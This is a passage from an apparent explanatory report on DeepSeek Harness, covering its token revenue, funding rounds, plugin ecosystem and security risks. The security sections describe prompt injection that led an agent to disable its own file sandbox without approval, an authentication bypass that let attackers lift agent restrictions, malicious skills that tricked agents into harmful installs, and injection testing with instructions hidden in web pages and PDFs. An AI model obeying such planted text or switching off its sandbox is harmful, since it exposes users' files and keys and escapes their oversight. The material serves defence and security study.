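Multiplying these costs by the 92 trillion tokens gives an estimate of what DeepSeek earns from Harness users. The estimate ranges from about $0.5 million a day, if every token went to V4.1 Flash at off-peak prices in the first mix, to about $21 million a day, if every token went to V4-Pro at peak prices in the third. The upper figure is impossible in practice, since peak prices apply for only 7 hours of a working day and many users surely choose the cheaper model.

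The range narrows if we assume that users send half their tokens at peak times and a fifth of all tokens to V4-Pro. Daily sales would then be about $1.5 million with the first mix, $3.5 million with the second and $6 million with the third. The lowest figure is the most plausible if most use resembles the test in Harness. It equals roughly one dollar per user per day, or about $540 million a year at a constant rate. No one outside DeepSeek knows V4-Pro's actual share of tokens, and a share of 40% instead of 20% would raise the lowest figure to about $2.2 million a day.

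All these figures assume that every user pays the list price. DeepSeek uses up a customer's granted balance before the customer's own money, so free credits lower its sales without lowering the token count. If a tenth of the tokens were free, sales would be a tenth lower. The 6 yuan credit for desktop users had expired by November. Even if all 1.54 million users had received it in full, its face value would have been about $1.4 million, roughly one day's estimated sales. Planned token grants to plugin developers may reduce sales more. DeepSeek has not said whether the 92 trillion tokens include its own employees' use, which would bring in no revenue, or whether large customers get private discounts.

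### Reported revenue

DeepSeek does not publish accounts, so its known revenue figures come from people who have seen them or heard them from Liang. The Information's *DeepSeek’s Revenue Reaches $70 Million as of July, Tenfold Jump from 2025* put revenue for the first seven months of 2026 at about 475 million yuan. In September, The Information's *DeepSeek’s Annualized Revenue Hits $1 Billion as Startup Finalizes $7.5 Billion Fundraising* reported annualized revenue of $1 billion, a figure Liang had given investors. Annualized revenue is a recent period's revenue scaled up to a full year, usually by multiplying one month's by twelve, so DeepSeek had not earned a billion dollars.

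Sacra gives annualised revenue of $450 million in July, $500 million in August and $1 billion in September. The doubling in September may reflect higher prices more than higher use. With the first mix and half the tokens used at peak times, V4.1 Flash cost almost twice as much in September as V4 Flash did before the August price rise, so the same work would have brought in nearly twice the revenue.

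A billion dollars a year from all of DeepSeek's API customers is about $2.7 million a day. The estimate of $1.5 million a day for Harness in November is more than half of that. This is possible, because Harness had only about a sixth as many daily users at the end of September as in November, and DeepSeek's total revenue has probably grown since. The higher estimates are less plausible, because at $6 million a day, Harness alone would bring in more than twice DeepSeek's entire reported revenue from six weeks earlier.

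### The case for giving it away

The simplest reason for DeepSeek to give Harness away is that it sells the tokens Harness uses. 张 writes that almost all of DeepSeek's revenue comes from API fees, since its chat app is free and has no advertising. *DeepSeek Harness 背后，梁文锋的野心* (登顶可选, 2026) describes Harness and models as complementary goods, like printers and ink, so when one becomes cheaper, people buy more of the other. If free software leads people to build more agents, demand for models grows, and DeepSeek can earn more even if it serves only part of the larger market. Harness also helps DeepSeek use its servers more evenly, because people can schedule slow jobs for the cheaper hours.

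钛媒体 makes the same point more bluntly, comparing Harness to a free motorway on which DeepSeek raises the price of fuel once there is enough traffic. The two announcements did come on the same day, but the comparison is weak because Harness also runs models from Anthropic, OpenAI and many others, and makes it easy to switch between them. 登顶可选 acknowledges that DeepSeek has made it easier for customers to leave, since they can change models without rebuilding their agents.

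Other companies also sell V4.1 Flash, and Merge lists several that charge less than DeepSeek's peak rate. DeepInfra charges $0.14 for new input, $0.42 for output and $0.0042 for cached input at all hours, including a temporary 30% discount. A day of 60 million tokens in the first mix would cost 38 cents there, compared with DeepSeek's 34 cents off-peak or 67 cents at peak. Baseten matches DeepSeek's peak rate for new input and output but charges five times as much for cached input, so the same day would cost $2.10. For agents, DeepSeek's price advantage over many other sellers of its model depends largely on how cheaply it can store and reload old text.

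Supporting rivals' models probably costs DeepSeek less than it seems. A programmer who prefers Anthropic's models could use Claude Code anyway, so DeepSeek loses few sales by supporting those models in Harness and gains a possible customer for routine work at a lower price. A harness that accepted only DeepSeek's models would also appeal less to companies that don't want to depend on one supplier. The November count gives this argument some support, since all 1.54 million users had chosen the official API, though an unknown number of others had not.

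A second motive is to win developers, though this would take longer to bring in money. A team that has spent months writing plugins, skills and working rules for Harness has a reason to keep using it, even if the team changes models often. 登顶可选 thinks this could give Harness a strong technical position over time. However, anyone may copy and modify Harness, and DeepSeek would still have to turn developers' loyalty to it into model sales. DeepSeek also disclaims control in its statement on Harness, saying that it does not consider official packages inherently more important than those from the community.

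Setting a standard would be worth more. If most developers built agents the way Harness does, DeepSeek could train its models for that environment before anyone else and have each new one work well in it at launch. 钛媒体 also argues that an open harness shows OpenAI's and Anthropic's products contain no secret, which leaves the model as the only part that companies can't standardise. This reasoning suits a company with the best model but is riskier for DeepSeek, whose strength has been price, because a neutral standard makes it as easy to switch to a better model as to a cheaper one.

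The weakest of the usual explanations for why Harness is free is that it supplies DeepSeek with training data. 钛媒体 writes that records of real tasks go back to DeepSeek and are used in its next round of training, but offers no evidence. Harness keeps its session logs wherever the user runs it. DeepSeek does receive the full context of requests to its official API, but that doesn't mean it trains on them.

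Of these motives, selling model use fits the known facts best. It explains both the free software and the higher prices, and it makes sense even with rivals present, as long as DeepSeek remains cheap. But it may not be Liang's main concern. 张 reports that Liang told investors that revenue growth was not a current priority, and that more than 70% of DeepSeek's computing power went to training new models rather than running existing ones.

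### Two funding rounds

DeepSeek can take that attitude because investors gave it far more money in 2026 than its customers did. It had taken no outside investment before June, when it raised more than 50 billion yuan (about $7.4 billion) at a valuation above $50 billion, according to *Inside DeepSeek's US$7.4 billion funding raise* (Li, 2026). Sacra says Liang personally contributed about 20 billion yuan of this and the technology company Tencent about 10 billion.

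The funding terms left Liang in control. TechHorizon (2026) reports in *DeepSeek千亿融资曝光* that every investor except the national AI fund had to put its money into an entity held by Liang, give up its voting rights and keep its shares for five years. These investors cannot force DeepSeek to charge for Harness or show a quick profit.

A second round in October was twice as large. 智东西, citing The Information, reported that it raised 105.5 billion yuan (about $15.8 billion) from nearly 30 investors. Tencent put in another 10 billion yuan, and the battery maker CATL and its chairman together put in the same amount. State-owned investors, including China Mobile and China Telecom, supplied about 27%, up from 2% in the first round. The valuation was 615.5 billion yuan, roughly 90 times the annualised revenue Liang had reported a few weeks earlier.

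DeepSeek did not comment when Global Times asked about its second funding round (*DeepSeek plans to raise $15b in new funding round*, 2026). Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* reports that company registration records later confirmed many of the investors' names. Gonzalez (2026) reports in *China's AI leader DeepSeek raises $15B* that analysts expect a stock market listing soon, and 张 names Shanghai as the location. Public shareholders may be less patient than the current investors.

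DeepSeek originally wanted 50 billion yuan. TechHorizon gives two reasons for doubling the target. The Chinese price of a server with eight Nvidia B300 chips had risen from 15 million to about 19 million yuan, more than five times the price in most other countries. DeepSeek also wanted a reserve in case the AI boom ended, since the share prices of two listed Chinese competitors, MiniMax and Zhipu, had already fallen sharply.

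### A data centre in Inner Mongolia

Much of the money will go into computing power. In July, Bloomberg reported that DeepSeek planned to add one gigawatt of capacity in Ulanqab, a city in Inner Mongolia about 350 kilometres from Beijing. A gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear reactor. 凤凰网's *DeepSeek拟在内蒙古建设大型AI数据中心 增加1吉瓦算力* (2026), a summary of the report, says DeepSeek would construct its own building and rent more capacity from other companies. Ulanqab's average temperature of about 4°C reduces the cost of cooling. The site would be much larger than any site a Chinese company now operates, though American companies are planning sites of 3 and 5 gigawatts.

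DeepSeek plans to equip its Inner Mongolia data centre with at least 160,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips, according to people familiar with the plan cited in TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026). Using Chinese chips would reduce DeepSeek's dependence on expensive Nvidia servers. But DeepSeek aims to have the first part of the centre running by late 2027 or early 2028, so it can't help meet the demand that Harness creates now.

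Liang told investors that DeepSeek might, as a stopgap, run its smaller models on graphics chips made for video games. In internal tests, the models ran well on those chips and could handle most everyday tasks, 张 reports. If the chips can serve Harness users, DeepSeek can keep its best chips for training.

### Usage is not profit

DeepSeek made a gross margin of 82.9% on its API in the first seven months of 2026, according to 张, so only about 17 cents of each dollar of revenue went directly on running the models. Harness looks very profitable if its margin is similar, but the 82.9% predates it. Later price rises should have improved the margin, while the very long contexts of agents may have reduced it. Across the whole company, the margin was 44.6% over the same seven months and the net loss was more than 700 million yuan (over $100 million), according to TechHorizon. The company-wide margin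 is probably lower because the free chat app costs money to run.

DeepSeek spent 11 billion yuan (about $1.6 billion) on infrastructure in those seven months, 23 times its revenue. Its loss was much smaller, presumably because accountants spread the cost of equipment over several years. If Harness brings in $540 million a year and the old API margin still applies, it leaves about $450 million, roughly a sixth of a year's infrastructure spending at that rate.

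TechHorizon compares DeepSeek with other model companies whose API sales grow without producing a profit. It reports that some people in the industry doubt whether DeepSeek has a clear commercial plan and worry that AI investment may be circular. Several of DeepSeek's investors make chips or sell computing capacity, so part of their investment may return to them as orders from DeepSeek, making both sides appear to grow.

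Harness users are valuable to DeepSeek only if they keep paying more than their tokens cost to process, and they can switch to a cheaper seller or another model by changing a setting. Rapid growth could even be a burden in the short term. DeepSeek uses less than 30% of its computing power to run existing models, so unless it can add chips quickly, a much larger Harness would compete with the training of its next model for computing power.

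## What would an official plugin marketplace change?

An official marketplace would give Harness users a default place to look for plugins and make DeepSeek answerable for what they find there. Users can already search for and install plugins inside the program, so the marketplace would probably matter more for trust and for keeping plugins working after an update than for convenience.

### How people find plugins now

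The nearest thing to an official plugin list is a GitHub page that shows all projects labeled with the topic "dsh-plugin". DeepSeek links to this page from its own site as "Community plugins". Authors choose the label themselves, so it is no evidence that a plugin works, or even that the project contains one.

By August 15, two days after the release, outside volunteers were sorting the collection into "awesome" lists (GitHub's usual name for hand-picked links on a subject), according to 量子位's *DeepSeek Harness插件一夜燃爆GitHub* (2026). Searchable websites followed. The makers of one, Cordis Plugin, wrote on Product Hunt, a site where developers announce new products, that people had to search GitHub, documentation and online discussions for useful plugins. Another site covered 236 plugins in August, with install commands and signs of whether each author was still active, according to Product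 Hunt's *DSH Plugin Manual*. HOL runs a plugin registry that ranks entries by a trust score and adds a separate security score. In November its three highest-ranked entries were all marked "Needs review" for security, and HOL warns that a scan does not guarantee safety.

Installing a plugin used to require a command in a terminal. Since version 0.2, users can install one by typing its npm package name into a page in Harness, where they can also read its description, see its source, and disable or remove it. This is easier, but users still have to know the exact package name.

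Community projects dealt with that problem too. *Best plugins for DeepSeek Harness every developer should use in 2026* (Harsh, 2026) lists two plugins for finding others, dsh-market and dsh-find-plugin. The first adds a shop to Harness where users can search for plugins by name, function or category and install them. *DeepSeek Harness不可错过的12款神器！还有崔添翼推荐的* (智东西, 2026) describes an experimental "Discover" tab that Harness itself had by October. Users who switch it on can add third-party catalogues, including dsh-market's, and install plugins from them. Harness therefore already has many of the functions of a marketplace, but DeepSeek doesn't supply or vouch for the catalogue. 智东西 reminds users that a listing in a community market is not an official mark of quality.

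Users can also skip the search and have Harness write the plugin they want in Creator mode.

### What the 35,000 plugins are

DeepSeek counted about 35,000 third-party plugins in early November, after very fast growth. During internal testing, fewer than 300 plugins carried the GitHub label. 量子位 found more than 700 labelled repositories (project folders) on August 15, and by August 17 there were more than 6,000, according to a rough count in 爱范儿's *网友把DeepSeek Harness玩成了赛博乐高，我们挑出了最有意思的11个插件* (2026). If DeepSeek's figure also counts labelled repositories, developers added an average of about 370 a day between August 17 and November 4. The chatbot framework Koishi took four years to reach 4,000 plugins.

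DeepSeek's announcement included four kinds of plugin as examples, 凤凰网 reported. The first is a workbench for people who make online videos and posts, with tools for noting ideas, writing scripts, designing covers and planning shots. The second is a design tool that turns an article into a web page, a set of picture cards or a cover. The third shows what is in an agent's context and how it changes, and the fourth lets users read, highlight, translate and take notes on academic papers in one place.

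Many other plugins are less serious. Early ones included virtual pets, a collection of 18 small games, and a theme that makes Harness look like Windows XP. A separate gallery just for themes soon opened.

DeepSeek did not explain how it counted, and counting repositories, bundles or individual plugins would give different totals. One repository can hold several plugins. The *DSH Plugin & Skill Collection* on GitHub holds three, which hide tool messages, estimate costs and preview files, although its introduction mentions only one. Qiniu explains that a bundle can also contain several plugins.

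Some entries contain little or no code for Harness. The leading entries in HOL's registry are mostly skills, which are written instructions for an agent, and Rotifer's bundle consists of skills and configuration. These can be as useful as code, but they are not plugins in Cordis's sense.

The total is also a poor measure of effort because an agent can write a plugin so quickly. At the speed of DeepSeek's Pomodoro demonstration, one agent working nonstop could produce 35,000 plugins in about 131 days. Most real plugins surely took longer, but many probably began the same way, which would help explain why Harness overtook Koishi's total within days.

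### Made or installed

According to Zhang, DeepSeek again said in its English post on X that 60% of active users had "built or installed" at least one third-party plugin, so reports that 60% had built one are wrong.

Arithmetic also makes the other version unlikely. If "active users" means the 1.54 million daily users, 60% is about 924,000 people. Even if a different person had written each of the 35,000 plugins, those people would be less than 4% of the group. The rest must have installed somebody else's plugin or made one without publishing it. Creator mode makes it easy to build a plugin for personal use, so the number of people who have built one could be well above 35,000, but DeepSeek has not published that number.

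The 60% figure is a poor measure of how much people depend on plugins. A user who installed the Windows XP theme counts the same as one whose agent fills in web forms every day with dsh-browser, a plugin that controls Chrome. Someone who tried a plugin once and removed it may count too.

### Plugins that stop working

Nobody seems to have published how many of the 35,000 plugins still have an active author. A plugin by the developer cloudhjx gives some idea of the work of maintaining one. It puts the Harness interface inside Obsidian, a note-taking program. Although it is an Obsidian plugin, it connects to Harness through the same official extension system that Harness plugins use, so changes in Harness can break it too.

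cloudhjx's page for the plugin shows about 14,000 downloads and 95 updates. Harness itself was less than four months old, so that is more than five updates a week. The developer has tested the plugin with versions 0.1.5-rc.1 to 0.2.2-rc.5 of Harness, lists 0.1.2 to 0.1.4 as incompatible, and promises nothing outside the tested range. Version 0.2.2, for example, changed how the interface checks that a user has permission to open it, which could leave the panel in Obsidian unavailable. The plugin then offers to reinstall an older Harness. It also includes a repair function for sessions that no longer open because a new version of Harness stores them differently, and a button that runs a rescue program if Harness won't start.

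Few free software developers can work at this pace. DSH Better Sidebar adds file management and code editing to the Harness window. It has about 4,400 GitHub stars, and Cui Tianyi has publicly recommended it, but its users still have to pick the release that matches their version of Harness.

On November 7, two days after the announcement, a developer complained publicly about these problems. An update could disable a plugin, and an incompatible plugin could crash Harness or prevent it from starting. DeepSeek's Cui replied that the team was improving upgrades and compatibility, and pointed to the coming official marketplace. DeepSeek had released a test version, 0.2.2-alpha.3, on November 3, as 智东西 reported, and had moved on to the first release candidate by the time Cui replied.

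### What DeepSeek has promised

The plan for a marketplace predates November. When the desktop app came out at the end of September, DeepSeek planned to build one, gradually stabilise the plugin interface, and reduce the work of adapting plugins to new versions.

In November, DeepSeek repeated these plans and its promise of better plugin security, and added a support programme for authors. The programme would offer token grants, technical exchange, and promotion of the authors' work. It would support both new ideas and improvements to existing plugins.

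DeepSeek said it is doing this because it wants Harness to become an "operating system for the agent era", 凤凰网 reported. DeepSeek would provide the general functions, and outside developers would serve particular professions, industries and personal tastes.

DeepSeek had only a form for plugin authors to express interest in the support programme, and had not published the rules or the size of the grants. It also appears not to have set an opening date for the marketplace or said publicly who may publish, whether anyone will review plugins first, whether authors may charge, or whether existing plugins will move in automatically.

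There is no sign that the marketplace or the support programme had opened by early December. In late November, Amplifying's entry for Harness still described both as planned, although parts of the entry dated from November 9.

### The directories of Claude Code and Codex

Anthropic already has an official marketplace for Claude Code, and users can add others. Each marketplace is a catalogue that Claude Code downloads, for example from a GitHub repository, so companies and individuals can publish plugins without going through Anthropic. In January, Chat2AnyLLM listed 43 marketplaces with 834 plugins between them.

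Anthropic's own plugin directory is much smaller. *Claude Plugins Official*, a listing on an outside website, showed 119 plugins in April. Anthropic manages the directory and describes its contents as high quality, so outside authors need the company's agreement to be listed. One outside plugin, from an advertising service, gives Claude Code 91 tools for running campaigns on Google, Meta, TikTok and LinkedIn. DeepSeek presumably has products like this in mind when it invites companies to connect their services to Harness.

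When a user types the install command during a session, Anthropic's Claude Code first opens a page where they can check what the plugin contains and choose where it should apply. Administrators can approve a marketplace so that Claude Code suggests plugins from it that suit the user's current folder.

A Claude Code plugin can contain skills, specialised agents, extra commands, hooks (which run automatically at set points) and language servers (which supply information about code). Codex plugins contain similar files. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to pay plugin authors, so DeepSeek's token grants would be unusual.

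DeepSeek would find it harder than either company to guarantee that its marketplace works well. Harness plugins can replace basic functions and rely on one another, so two plugins that work separately can fail together, and 35,000 plugins make more than 600 million possible pairs. DeepSeek could test popular plugins with the standard version of Harness, but not every combination that users might install.

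### What DeepSeek could do that volunteers cannot

DeepSeek's main advantage over the community directories is that it knows which parts of Harness will change next. It could test plugins against a new version before release, warn their authors and hold back an update that would break the plugins, while volunteers can only react after the release. A marketplace would also show DeepSeek which plugins a change would affect and how many people use them, though it would not by itself make the interface stable.

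The same information would help with ranking. Outside lists rely heavily on GitHub stars, which can mislead. OpenDesign, an open-source design program, had about 103,000 stars in October, far more than any other project in 智东西's selection, but it works with many agents, and most of the people who starred it may never have used it with Harness. DeepSeek calculated that 60% of users had made or installed a plugin, so it evidently has some data on plugin use. A ranking based on how many people keep a plugin after a month would be much more useful than one based on stars.

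An official listing could also help users tell a genuine plugin from a harmful one, if DeepSeek reviewed the plugins it listed. The reviews would cost money. Zeztz's *DeepSeek Harness 发布后，Agent 这门生意变了* (2026), a commentary from the week after the release, argued that the more open a plugin system is, the more its owner must spend on security reviews, compatibility tests and version management.

DeepSeek hopes that a large choice of plugins will keep people on Harness. Analysts told Zhang that DeepSeek could then compete with OpenAI and Anthropic on the range of its applications instead of the price of its models, if it keeps its core users. But plugins give people little reason to stay when they also work elsewhere. Planning with Files, which saves an agent's plans and progress so that it can resume a long task, supports many coding agents besides Harness. Glama's *DeepSeek Harness Plugin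 MCP* describes a tool that lets any agent find, install and run plugins from the Harness page on GitHub, so a rival could benefit from the collection without building its own.

### What authors would gain

Plugin authors have little protection against imitation. Many publish their source code, and a user who likes a plugin can ask an agent to write a similar one. A plugin that depends on an outside service or specialised data is harder to copy, which may be why DeepSeek is trying to attract companies as well as hobbyists.

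DeepSeek may also compete with plugin authors, as it did with the volunteers who had packaged Harness as a desktop app. The plans it announced in September include long-term memory and browser control, both of which community plugins already offer. If an author succeeds with a general function, DeepSeek may add it to the standard version, where most users will find it first. The author's version can in principle still replace DeepSeek's, but it would have to be clearly better.

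Token grants would cover some of an author's costs without providing an income. A billion tokens cost only about $6 with V4.1 Flash at off-peak prices, or about $63 with V4-Pro at peak prices, if 99% of them come from the prompt cache, as in the test described earlier. That would pay for a good deal of development and testing with an agent, but not for a person's time to release five updates a week.

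Zeztz thought that Harness would succeed as a platform only if the people who build on it make money. Suppliers could specialise in one part, such as a secure sandbox or a system for approving an agent's actions, and sell it to companies whose rules the standard version does not meet. These suppliers could find customers without a marketplace. A hobbyist with a useful plugin needs a marketplace more, and would benefit most if DeepSeek let authors charge for their work.

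## What can go wrong when people install plugins?

A Harness plugin can read a user's files, copy stored keys, run commands and send data over the network. Its code runs inside Harness with the same permissions as the person who started the program, so a malicious or badly written plugin can do almost anything that person could.

### What a plugin can reach

Suppose a user installs a Pomodoro timer by an unknown author. The timer needs only a window and a clock, but its code can also open the user's tax return and the file that holds their API key, and send both to a website. The code can do this without the model, so the agent makes no tool call and Harness doesn't ask the user for approval.

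The makers of dshpkg, the outside tool for auditing plugins, also warn on PyPI that plugins are arbitrary code with access to the user's session, keys and files. They have an interest in stressing the danger, but 雷峰网 reported on September 1 that an installed plugin could read the user's API key. It also found that the strictest permission setting had no effect. DeepSeek may have fixed the setting since. DeepSeek's customers pay in advance, so someone who steals a key can spend only the remaining balance. Keys for other services may have no such limit.

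The risk depends on what the user installs, since people use the word "plugin" for several things:

| What the user installs | How it acts | Do approval and the sandbox apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Code plugin | Runs inside Harness | Not to what its own code does |
| Skill | Gives the model instructions | Yes, because the agent has to make tool calls |
| MCP server | Runs as a separate program and offers tools | Only to the agent's calls, not to what the server does by itself |

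A skill is therefore easier to control than a code plugin, as long as the user hasn't switched approval off.

Claude Code has similar problems. In a guide to securing Claude Code plugins, Red Hat (2026) warns that they can include shell commands that run at the start of every session, before the user types anything. A compromised command can read the user's cloud credentials or install more software. Red Hat considers harmful instructions in skill files even more dangerous, because no automated defence against them exists.

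### What Cordis can enforce

Shi and colleagues describe a partial defence in the Cordis paper. Each plugin lists the services it needs, and Cordis raises an error if the plugin tries to use an unlisted one through ctx in the usual way. A user or administrator can review the list before the plugin runs and ask, for example, why a timer needs the shell.

Services can also apply finer rules. A file service could limit a plugin to reading one folder, and a database service could give community plugins read-only access while core plugins keep full access. An administrator can change these rules while Harness is running, without restarting any plugin.

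These checks work for honest plugins, though the list may be incomplete because an author can look up a service without listing it. A malicious plugin can bypass the services altogether. It runs in the same process as the rest of Harness, so it can reach the underlying objects directly, and it can use Node.js's built-in functions to open files and connect to the network.

Shi and colleagues therefore conclude that untrusted plugins need a sandbox outside the programming language, such as a restricted process or a container. The plugin would use Harness's services through a bridge, which could let it call them as if they were local. However, these calls are slower and can fail halfway, so developers would have to design the services to allow for both problems.

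By default, Harness does not isolate plugins from one another in this way. Verdent warns users not to treat the chosen workspace as a sandbox, and Landlock does not restrict anything until someone configures it.

An add-on from the cloud company Blaxel moves the agent's file work and shell commands to a sandbox in the cloud, and the user has to transfer any changes back explicitly. A destructive command would then damage only the copy in the cloud. But the interface, the conversation and the credentials stay on the user's computer, and a malicious plugin running inside Harness would also be there, outside the sandbox.

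### A critical flaw in August

Harness itself had a serious security flaw within two weeks of its release. On August 25, 凤凰网 reported a warning from the Chinese security company Qi'anxin, which rated the flaw 9.8 out of 10 for severity. The flaw could let an attacker without an API key take control of an agent and run commands on the computer it was running on.

According to VulnCheck's *DeepSeek Harness < 0.1.2-alpha.1 Authentication Bypass via Host Header Spoofing*, the cause was that Harness recognised requests from the user's own machine by a field that the sender fills in, instead of checking where the connection came from. An attacker who got past this check could remove the agent's restrictions and read every stored conversation. VulnCheck rates the flaw 9.4 on a newer version of the scale, and OSV's *CVE-2026-82533* (2026), a public record published on September 8, gives the same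 score. Both notices give the same cause, so they appear to describe one flaw.

The attack that Qi'anxin described worked only if the user had made Harness's control interface reachable from the internet. Someone who ran Harness only on a laptop at home was much less exposed. At the time of the warning, Qi'anxin had seen no sign that anyone had used the flaw in an attack, although a working demonstration was already public.

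Attackers could also get in through the agent. The Hacker News' *DeepSeek Harness Flaw Let AI Agents Disable Their Own File Sandbox* (2026) reported that an attacker's text could lead an agent to switch off its file sandbox without the user's approval. It lists 0.1.2-alpha.2 as the first fixed release on npm. Users need at least that version, but some may have stayed on an older one because updating would have broken their plugins.

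This kind of attack, in which someone hides instructions in material that an agent will read, is called prompt injection. *Security Assessment of DeepSeek Harness with A.I.G* (2026) describes how to test Harness for it. The researchers place instructions in web pages, skills and the hidden data of PDF files, then check the session record to see whether those instructions changed what the agent did. They note that each added tool or skill gives untrusted text another route to the model. Even an honest plugin that fetches web pages can therefore make an agent easier to attack.

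Harness's competitors have had serious flaws too. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) confirms two in Claude Code that Anthropic has since repaired. One let a project's code run before the user had agreed to trust the project, and the other could leak API keys at the same stage. Participants in a 2026 hacking contest in Berlin demonstrated working attacks on Claude Code, Codex and Cursor. Harness's flaw is therefore weak evidence that its developers are unusually careless, though an interface that could give someone control of an agent without a password was a basic mistake.

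### What audits of skills found

No one seems to have published an audit of a large sample of Harness plugins. The closest evidence comes from marketplaces for agent skills, particularly ClawHub, the public collection for the open-source agent OpenClaw.

*Beyond Maliciousness* (Pandey, Singh and colleagues, 2026) examined 6,309 skills from the marketplaces ClawHub and skillsmp in July and August, measuring what each skill could do as well as whether it seemed malicious. Half contained evidence that they could run shell commands. About 35% could read files, 31% could change files, 31% could send data over the network, and 13% could reach passwords or keys. Most were probably harmless, since a skill that publishes a website, for example, needs the network and a password. But a mistake in one, or a later change by its author, could do a lot of damage.

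Users can learn little of this from a skill's description. Of the 6,061 skills with a readable header, only 770 listed any tools, and 59% of those lists left out something the skill could do. The list does not restrict the skill either. In at least one major agent, it removes the confirmation prompts for the listed tools, and the skill can still use all the others.

Estimates of how many skills are malicious vary enormously:

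| Collection | Skills examined | Result | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| ClawHub, early audit by Koi Research | 2,857 | 341 malicious | 12% |
| ClawHub and skillsmp, summer 2026 | 6,309 | about 1 in 20 suspicious or malicious | 5% |
| ClawHub, May 31, 2026 | 67,453 | 206 malicious | 0.3% |
| Public collections, earlier study | 98,380 | 157 confirmed malicious | 0.16% |

The lowest figure comes from the strictest test, in which researchers ran 4,287 suspicious skills in a controlled environment and counted only those that misbehaved. This would have missed any malicious skill that had looked innocent at first. The 5% comes from automated judgements, and Pandey and colleagues do not report how many were false alarms. They did read 140 apparently harmless skills in full and found no missed threats.

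The high early figure for ClawHub reflects an organised campaign. *SkillLite* (Ou, Deng and colleagues, 2026) cites a March statement by the technology company Cisco that attackers had planted more than 800 malicious skills there, about 20% of the collection. By the end of May, ClawHub had grown so much that 800 would have been little more than 1% of the skills still public there. One month's percentage is therefore a poor guide to the next month's, even for the same marketplace.

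Automated scanning is of limited help because scanners often flag different skills. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) compared three scanners on the 67,453 skills. VirusTotal combines the results of about 70 antivirus programs, a second scanner looks for dangerous patterns in code and text, and NVIDIA's SkillSpector checks whether a skill's instructions could make an agent do something risky. All three flagged the same skill in only 468 cases, or 0.69% of the total. Of the skills flagged by at least one scanner, 81.9% were flagged by only one.

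The scanners disagree in large part because they look for different things. VirusTotal flagged 150 of the 206 skills that ClawHub judged malicious, whereas SkillSpector flagged only 14. Of the 25,504 skills that ClawHub judged merely suspicious, SkillSpector flagged three quarters. A marketplace that used only one scanner would miss whole categories of risk. But the study can't show which scanner was right, because ClawHub's own verdicts are also automated, and most of the authors work for the foundation behind OpenClaw or for NVIDIA.

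### "DeepSeek-Claw"

Attackers have already used DeepSeek's name to distribute a malicious skill called "DeepSeek-Claw," which tricked developers and their agents into carrying out harmful installation steps. CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service of the European Union's institutions, described the case in June, according to Ou and colleagues.

This was an OpenClaw skill, and the report on it came out two months before Harness did. No confirmed attack through a Harness plugin appears to have become public by early December. But the trick would work at least as well with Harness, because users install plugins by typing the name of an npm package, and npm has a long history of malicious packages with names similar to those of popular ones.

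The percentages from skill marketplaces don't reliably show how many of Harness's 35,000 plugins are malicious. Rates of 0.16% and 5% would mean 56 and 1,750 malicious plugins, but the true number could lie outside this range because ClawHub scans skills before publishing them, while anyone can add the "dsh-plugin" label to a GitHub project.

Harness users likewise cannot rely on an author's own description, or on a single scan or review. Badhe and Tiwari (2026) point out in *Agent Skill Security* that a trusted skill can become harmful through an update, whether from its author or from someone who has taken over the author's account. This is a particular problem for Harness, where authors may have to release several updates a week to keep their plugins working.

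A Harness code plugin also gives attackers an advantage over a skill, because its code runs inside Harness without the model having to carry out any instructions. With a malicious skill, the model may refuse the instructions or the user may reject the command.

### A theft and the session log

Even without a malicious plugin, Harness can send private information to another company. With the official API, that includes the text of any file the agent has opened.

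On November 29, 0xAA, the pseudonymous founder of WTF Academy, described an investigation into the theft of a friend's cryptocurrency. *DeepSeek Harness Blamed for $1M Crypto Theft After Uploading Session Logs* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the friend, Lee, first estimated the loss at about $500,000 from 15 to 20 wallets and later at almost $1 million. Harness had read a settings file where Lee kept a private key, which gives control of a wallet, and did not hide the key.

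Lee blames the plugin dsh-session-log-deepseek, which is part of Harness and runs by default. According to Faisal, it sends session logs to DeepSeek's servers. That would mean the log on the user's computer is not the only copy, which many users probably do not know. DeepSeek had not commented.

Nobody has shown that the upload led to the theft. For that to happen, a thief would have had to obtain the key from DeepSeek's servers or on the way there. Malware on Lee's computer, another plugin or another program could also have copied the file. If Lee was using the official API, switching off the upload would not have kept the key from DeepSeek, because the text of the file would have been in the context anyway. It is safer to keep such files where the agent cannot read them.

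### DeepSeek's servers and the alternatives

When its chat app became popular in early 2025, DeepSeek said in its privacy policy that it stored personal data on servers in China. In January 2025, Italy's data protection authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italian users' data. A few days later, Australia banned DeepSeek's products and web services from government devices. Both measures came more than a year before Harness. The Italian order was a response to the chat service, but the Australian ban was broad enough that government employees there should not assume Harness is exempt.

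A company that is not allowed to send its data to DeepSeek can still use Harness with another provider, even one that runs DeepSeek's models. That provider receives the context under its own terms, as does any intermediary, such as OpenRouter. Customers should also check whether the session-log plugin is active, because changing the model may not switch off other connections.

Users who run the model on their own hardware don't have to send the context to an outside provider. This gives the best protection from such providers, but it requires expensive machines or a weaker model. Even then, a malicious plugin can still send files anywhere.

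### Agents that write their own plugins

In Creator mode, the agent writes the plugin itself. This removes the risk from an unknown author, but the agent can make mistakes or follow instructions hidden in a web page it has read. A new plugin can do harm even when the agent tests it in memory, because its code runs inside Harness during the test.

In the session log, a user can read the code the agent wrote, the commands it ran and any change to its permissions. But the log records what passes through the model, and a plugin can act without using the model. If the finished plugin sends a file to a website every night, the log may contain the code that does this but no record of the transfers.

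An approval prompt also leaves a gap, because it can show the user that the agent wants to install a plugin but not everything the plugin will do later. The user would have to read the code to find out, and few people will read more than 600 lines before installing a Pomodoro timer.

Developers are already testing agents that repeatedly improve their harnesses. *PluginRSI* (Shi, Miao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which one agent studies another's successes and failures, rewrites one plugin at a time, and keeps each version that raises the score on a small set of tasks. The system then combines the best plugins into a new harness and repeats the process, without changing the models themselves.

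The researchers developed the harnesses on 400 software repair tasks and tested them on another 100. With OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, the best harness solved 65% of the test tasks, compared with 55% for the best competing method and 39% for a very simple harness. With the Chinese model Kimi-K3, the figures were 69%, 63% and 41%. The improvement over the simple harness is large, but the lead over the best competitor with Kimi-K3 is only six tasks out of 100, which could be partly luck.

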